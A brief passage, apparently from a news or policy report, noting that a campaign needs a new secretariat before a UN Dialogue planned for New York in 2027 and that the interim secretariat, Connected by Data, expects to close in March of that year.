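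The campaign also needs a new secretariat before the next Dialogue, which the UN plans to hold in New York in 2027. Connected by Data, the interim secretariat, expects to close in March of that year.
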